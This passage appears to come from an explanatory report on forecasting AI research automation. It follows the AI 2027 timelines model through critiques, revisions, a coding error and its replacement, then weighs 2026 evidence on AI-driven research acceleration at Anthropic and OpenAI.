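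The deeper disagreement was about whether such a model is useful. Titotal thought people should not base major decisions on a model that lacks strong theoretical or empirical support, and should prefer plans that work under extreme uncertainty. AI Futures Project replied that people cannot avoid making assumptions about timelines. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, for example, has to consider whether AI will change the profession before the degree pays off. It thought a flawed model combined with intuition was better than intuition alone.

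Outside readers were divided too. One commenter thought the technical details were parameters adjusted to fit the authors' intuitions, and that this made the forecast weaker evidence than a simple extrapolation. Lifland mostly agreed that the number of free parameters was a reason to distrust the forecast. Another writer praised titotal's analysis but thought titotal was holding the forecast to the standards of physics when nobody had offered a better alternative.

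The model influenced the story less than many readers assumed. Kokotajlo explained that 2027 was his own median when the project began in early 2024, and that the timelines model was mostly a sanity check. Later modelling helped move his median to 2028, but rewriting the scenario would have taken too much work. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland described the timelines and takeoff forecasts as mainly an explanation of the authors' reasoning. Errors in the model therefore weaken the published case for the scenario's date but do not directly refute it.

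### The May 2025 revision

Lifland had already revised both methods in May 2025, after suggestions from another critic, Peter Johnson, who also received $500. The revision appeared on the website in June, after titotal had written most of the critique. The changes moved Lifland's median for time horizon extension from August 2027 to February 2029, and for benchmarks-and-gaps from December 2028 to March 2030.

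| Change | Time horizon extension (months) | Benchmarks-and-gaps (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns to research effort | +13 | +8 |
| Superexponential growth more likely at longer horizons | +5 | −1 |
| Uncertainty about software's share of progress | +3 | +2 |
| Software's share raised from 50% to 55% | −1 | −3 |
| New schedule for growth in research staff | 0 | +4 |
| New schedule for compute growth | 0 | +2 |
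| Uncertainty about the 10% reduction | +1 | +1 |

Lifland measured each effect separately with 5,000 simulations, so they do not add up exactly to the total shifts of 18 and 15 months.

The largest change was that the revised version applies the multiplier to research effort, whereas the April version applied it to the rate of algorithmic progress. In the revised version, each equal step of progress requires total effort to double. If effort is already growing exponentially, a multiplier that jumps to 2 and stays there eventually adds only one extra step, so progress keeps accelerating only if the multiplier keeps rising.

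Titotal welcomed the error range for the 10% but objected to the new treatment of superexponential growth, which now had a 25% chance of applying from the start and could also begin later, for a total chance of about 90%. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that their argument is stronger at longer horizons, since going from 100 to 1,000 years seems much easier than going from 1 to 10 days.

### The interpolation error

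The revision left a mistake in the way the multiplier rose between its starting and final values. Lifland had intended to interpolate the part above 1, which is the speedup that AI adds. The code interpolated the whole multiplier instead. Halfway from 1.1 to 8.5, the two rules give:

Intended: 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

In the code: √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06

The total pace at the halfway point should therefore have been about 1.4 times the 2024 pace, but the code made it 2.0. The multiplier rose too early, although its endpoints were correct. Over a distance of 60 months, roughly the median in time horizon extension, the formula above gives 31 months with the error and 39 without it. In the full simulation, correcting the error made the median about 9 months later.

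Titotal had not identified this line of code, but running the model backwards had exposed its effect. With the intended rule, the multiplier approaches 1 in the past and never falls below it. AI Futures Project compared the corrected curve with six people's estimates of the multiplier for earlier models and found a reasonable match. All six had worked on the forecasts or were connected to the project, so the comparison shows that the curve fits insiders' estimates, but not that it fits measured speedups.

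The correction also made the superexponential curve fit past time horizons much better, which the authors attributed largely to luck. It made the exponential curve fit the earliest models worse.

Together, the May changes and the correction moved Lifland's median for time horizon extension from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The replacement model, described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), puts full coding automation about three to five years later than the original did, in significant part because its authors expect smaller speedups before then.

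## What replaced the original model, and what has been measured since?

The original AI 2027 forecasts used a hand-entered estimate of the multiplier at each milestone. The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025, calculates the multiplier from the people, AIs and chips involved in the research.

### How the new model works

Effective compute is still training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms, but algorithmic efficiency now grows through a loop:

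1. The model adds up the coding work of human engineers and AI agents. AIs can do a larger share of coding tasks as effective compute rises.
2. It combines this coding labour with the company's compute for experiments. Extra labour helps less and less if compute does not grow with it.
3. It adjusts for research taste, which determines how much the company learns from each experiment. AIs' taste also improves with effective compute.
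4. It converts the resulting research effort into better algorithms. Ideas get harder to find, so each improvement takes more effort than the last.
5. It multiplies algorithmic efficiency by training compute to get the effective compute for the next round.

The multiplier is the pace of algorithmic progress in this loop divided by the pace without AI labour.

The main milestone is the Automated Coder (AC), the point at which a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The December version used METR's time horizon to estimate how much effective compute an AC needs. Each author guessed the horizon at which AIs could replace the engineers, and the model extrapolated the past relationship between horizon and effective compute to that horizon. In the model, the horizon depends on effective compute rather than directly on the date, so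 a shortage of chips delays the AC and faster research brings it forward.

After the AC, additional coding labour matters less because experiments have to wait for chips. Progress on fixed compute then keeps accelerating only if AIs' research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. In some simulations, superintelligence follows a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) within months, while in others the acceleration stops until the company gets more compute. Lifland's settings gave a 26% chance of going from AC to superintelligence within a year, which he raised to 30% in his overall view. The original takeoff forecast had a median of about a year for a similar transition.

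### Why coding automation moved later

The authors' forecast for full coding automation shifted by three to five years, which they attributed mostly to better modelling of how AI speeds up research, and less to new evidence about AI. In the old model, the multiplier followed a preset curve, and a coding error made that curve rise too early. In the new model, experiment compute limits how much partly automated coding can speed up research. They also expected growth in compute and staff to slow.

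Lifland's settings gave a median of late 2030 for the AC, but he put his own median in 2032 to allow for unknown mistakes and possible shortages of training data. Kokotajlo's median was late 2029. He said his intuition pointed to an earlier date but he mostly trusted the model.

### The forecasts of early and mid-2026

By spring, Kokotajlo and Lifland had both moved back towards earlier dates. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave Kokotajlo's AC median as mid-2028 and Lifland's as mid-2030. METR had released a new version of its time horizon measurements with a faster trend, and new models had stayed on that trend. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an AC would need, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6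 had impressed him.

This last change shows a weakness of the method: nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an AC. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) therefore added two other ways to estimate the effective compute an AC needs.

They gave the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. A simple version assumes that the part of the uplift above 1 grows exponentially. If uplift is u now, the part above 1 doubles every D months, and an AC corresponds to an uplift of U, the wait is:

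t = D × log₂[(U − 1)/(u − 1)]

Kokotajlo's medians were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an AC uplift of 20, which gives 21 months, or May 2028. Other plausible inputs change the date considerably:

| Present uplift | Doubling time (months) | Wait from August 2026 (months) | Date of the AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 15 | November 2027 |
| 4 | 5 | 13 | September 2027 |
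| 1.04 | 5 | 44 | April 2030 |

The uplift of 4 was the average answer in an Anthropic staff survey in April 2026. The 1.04 was the low end of the 1.04 to 1.2 range found in a METR study, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The 3.5 months also came from Anthropic's surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken literally, that is a doubling time of two months, but the forecasters corrected for it because the later survey followed the release of an unusually strong model, Claude Mythos Preview.

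The full model uses current uplift and its growth rate to calculate how much effective compute would automate all coding. It also lets growth speed up as AI accelerates research.

The revenue method relates a company's yearly revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The model treats the ECI as a straight-line function of the logarithm of effective compute:

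ECI = a + b × log(E)

Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the index was rising about 15 points a year. The forecasters expected revenue to grow more slowly, by five to seven times a year, and guessed what a company would earn when it first had an AC. Revenue is easy to measure but only loosely related to coding ability, since it also depends on profit margins and on how much compute a company uses to serve customers.

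The three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is limited evidence, because he chose the inputs to each method himself, and the update acknowledged that existing views might have influenced such choices. The authors' forecasts moved only slightly earlier. Brendan Halstead, who had joined the forecasting, gave a 60% chance of an AC by January 2030.

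In February 2026, AI Futures Project estimated that quantitative measures of AI progress were advancing at about 65% of the pace in AI 2027. It raised the estimate to about 75% in July and gave a range of 70% to 90% in August. At 75% of the scenario's pace, an AC would arrive in mid-2027. The speedup of AI research was further behind the scenario than the other measures, partly because AI Futures Project had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began.

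### Coding speed and research output

Most direct reports from companies concern individual tasks or people, and inferring the multiplier from them takes several further steps. Staff surveys give the highest numbers. Anthropic employees informally reported an uplift of about 12 from internal models in autumn 2026, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). But people are poor judges of their own speedup. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier survey in an Anthropic risk report was weak evidence about risk, because of the survey's small sample, its wording and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

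The amount of code written is not a reliable measure of useful output. In a discussion of an analysis by METR researcher Thomas Kwa, one commenter said they could test more product ideas more quickly but found good ones about as often as before. Another noted that if half the work is not coding and nothing can replace it, even instant coding could at most double useful output.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reported that the company's researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments. OpenAI expected overall progress to grow more slowly than these measures. A November follow-up, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), reported that agents working alone completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that agents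 did well at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the time on code for running models. This unevenness matters for the multiplier because work that agents cannot do may hold up the rest.

These figures also cast doubt on AI 2027's time horizons. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculated that the scenario's horizons at 80% success were over 110 times longer than those for real work inside OpenAI and Google. The gap grew between June and October. Some gap is unsurprising because company work is much messier than METR's test tasks, but one this large is a good reason to rely less on the time horizon to predict when the AC will arrive. It is weaker evidence about the multiplier, since AIs can still speed up research by doing many short tasks quickly.

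### Total progress at Anthropic

The most direct evidence about the pace of research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

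This estimate covers total progress, including the contribution of compute. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures behind it. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because it tunes its models less to benchmarks. A true speedup of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR.

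METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

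The blogger nostalgebraist offers an alternative explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of running comments begun in 2024. The pace of OpenAI's progress on the ECI also roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Coding agents were then too weak to explain that change. Anthropic's public models showed a similar jump only in late 2025, so the company may have gained the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later. Epoch AI likewise found that an earlier acceleration coincided with reasoning models and heavier reinforcement learning, although one of its four measures showed no acceleration.

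This explanation fits the timing of Anthropic's jump, and METR thought factors other than AI assistance probably contributed in late 2025. It fits less well with METR's view that AI accounts for most of the speedup that remained a year later, but the evidence for that view is redacted.

Google DeepMind said it had seen no significant acceleration in its own progress, Decrypt reported in October 2026 in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. A month later, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. His remark includes no rate to compare with METR's estimate.

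### Seven times faster, or twice?

OpenAI's data seem to show a much larger acceleration. In November, the company published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on unseen code from its own codebase, measured after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Log-perplexity is lower when a model predicts the code better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

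If log-perplexity fell linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, total progress would also be 7.1 times as fast. If half of progress came from algorithms and compute grew as before, the multiplier would be about 13, well above the 5 that AI 2027 assigned to a superhuman coder. A multiplier that high is hard to believe for a company whose agents failed at more than half of its two-to-four-hour research tasks.

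OpenAI's compute for pretraining may well have jumped instead. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, pointed out that the company had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, and that its president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026 as the result of two years of research. Once OpenAI solved these problems, it could have applied a backlog of ordinary human research and spare compute within months. This is speculative, but it explains why the break came so suddenly.

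The ECI shows no comparable break for OpenAI. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a hypothesis from METR that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs. A model could then become much better at predicting text without improving as much on tests that let it reason at length. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, noted in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code.

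METR had faced this difficulty in its August 2025 pilot survey of eight forecasting experts and ten superforecasters (people with an excellent record at prediction). METR asked them about a threefold acceleration, specifically whether effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. To compare an old model with a new one, the forecasters had to imagine how much more compute the old algorithms would need to match the new model, after about three months of adapting those algorithms to the larger scale.

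To compare the performance of two very different models, the definition relied on an imaginary panel of experts who would judge the models' relative economic value. METR rejected perplexity as a measure because it misses improvements made after pretraining, and no single benchmark was adequate either. Under this definition, the median probability of a threefold acceleration was 20% among expert forecasters and 8% among superforecasters. Supposing that AIs already outperformed humans at month-long research projects raised the superforecasters' median to 18% but left the expert forecasters' almost unchanged, at 20.5%.

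The AI Futures Model ran into the same problem. Its August update made the ECI the main measure on the model's website, because effective compute has to be defined using some measure of capability. The update also expressed doubt that a single quantity of training compute could still describe how capable an AI model is.

### From a doubling to a multiplier

Suppose that algorithms supply half of ordinary progress, compute keeps growing at its old rate and AI causes the whole speedup. Total progress then runs at (1 + m)/2 times its old pace, so a doubling means:

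(1 + m)/2 = 2, and m = 3

The same rule converts METR's other figures:

| Total pace compared with the past | What the figure is | Implied multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Low value that would not surprise METR | 1.6 |
| 1.4 | Estimate with all developers' models | 1.8 |
| 1.7 | About 80% of the speedup, attributed to AI | 2.4 |
| 1.9 | Estimate from Anthropic's index | 2.8 |
| 3 | High value that would not surprise METR | 5 |

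The threefold acceleration covered in the pilot survey therefore matches the progress multiplier of a superhuman coder if AI causes all of the acceleration and compute growth does not change.

Cotra makes a similar conversion and gets a speedup of 2.5 to 3 in algorithmic progress. She then estimates how much faster researchers must be working. If labour and experiment compute matter equally and combine by multiplication, the labour speedup is the square of the algorithmic speedup. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's contribution, she uses a range of 2 to 3 for algorithms, which gives 4 to 9 for labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she raises the labour figure to about 10. A company's total progress, algorithmic progress and labour can therefore speed up by factors of about 2, 3 and 10 in the same month.

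A measured doubling of the pace of progress may correspond to a multiplier well above or below 3. If algorithms supply 40% of ordinary progress, the multiplier is 3.5, and if they supply 70%, it is 2.4. A new training method, faster hiring or more compute for experiments could also raise the pace without help from AI, which would make the true multiplier lower. A benchmark index may also rise faster than effective compute if developers focus training on the kinds of tasks it contains.

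Another difference, which could make the multiplier higher, is that METR compared Anthropic with its own past, while AI 2027's definition compares a company today with a hypothetical version of itself that has no AI help. If recent progress has used up the easy ideas, that hypothetical company would advance more slowly than the real one did in 2024.

### The November forecast

METR's report changed the AI 2027 team's views more than any other piece of evidence that autumn. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was making total progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%. They now thought a SAR would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. Kokotajlo, the most aggressive forecaster among them, had previously put the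 chance of one before 2029 at 50%.

They compared several methods of forecasting when a SAR would arrive. Extending the recent trend in research taste gave July or September 2027, while extending staff members' reports of their own uplift gave mid-2028. They also kept only the runs of the AI Futures Model in which AI sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026, and the median SAR date in those runs was February 2027. That date deserves the least weight, because those runs were very unlikely under the model. They explored why the model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

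They also put the 1.7 five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, but the simple conversion does not reproduce that lead. It gives a multiplier of 2.4, which is between the scenario's 1.5 for early 2026 and Dean's average of 4 for the first quarter of 2027. On those numbers, Anthropic was close to the scenario's schedule or slightly behind it.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, agreed that full automation of AI research now looked closer but was less sure that progress would keep accelerating afterwards. Anthropic's speedup is evidence against the extreme view that extra research labour barely helps unless compute grows faster too. But it doesn't rule out a limit at several times today's pace, a speed no company has yet reached.
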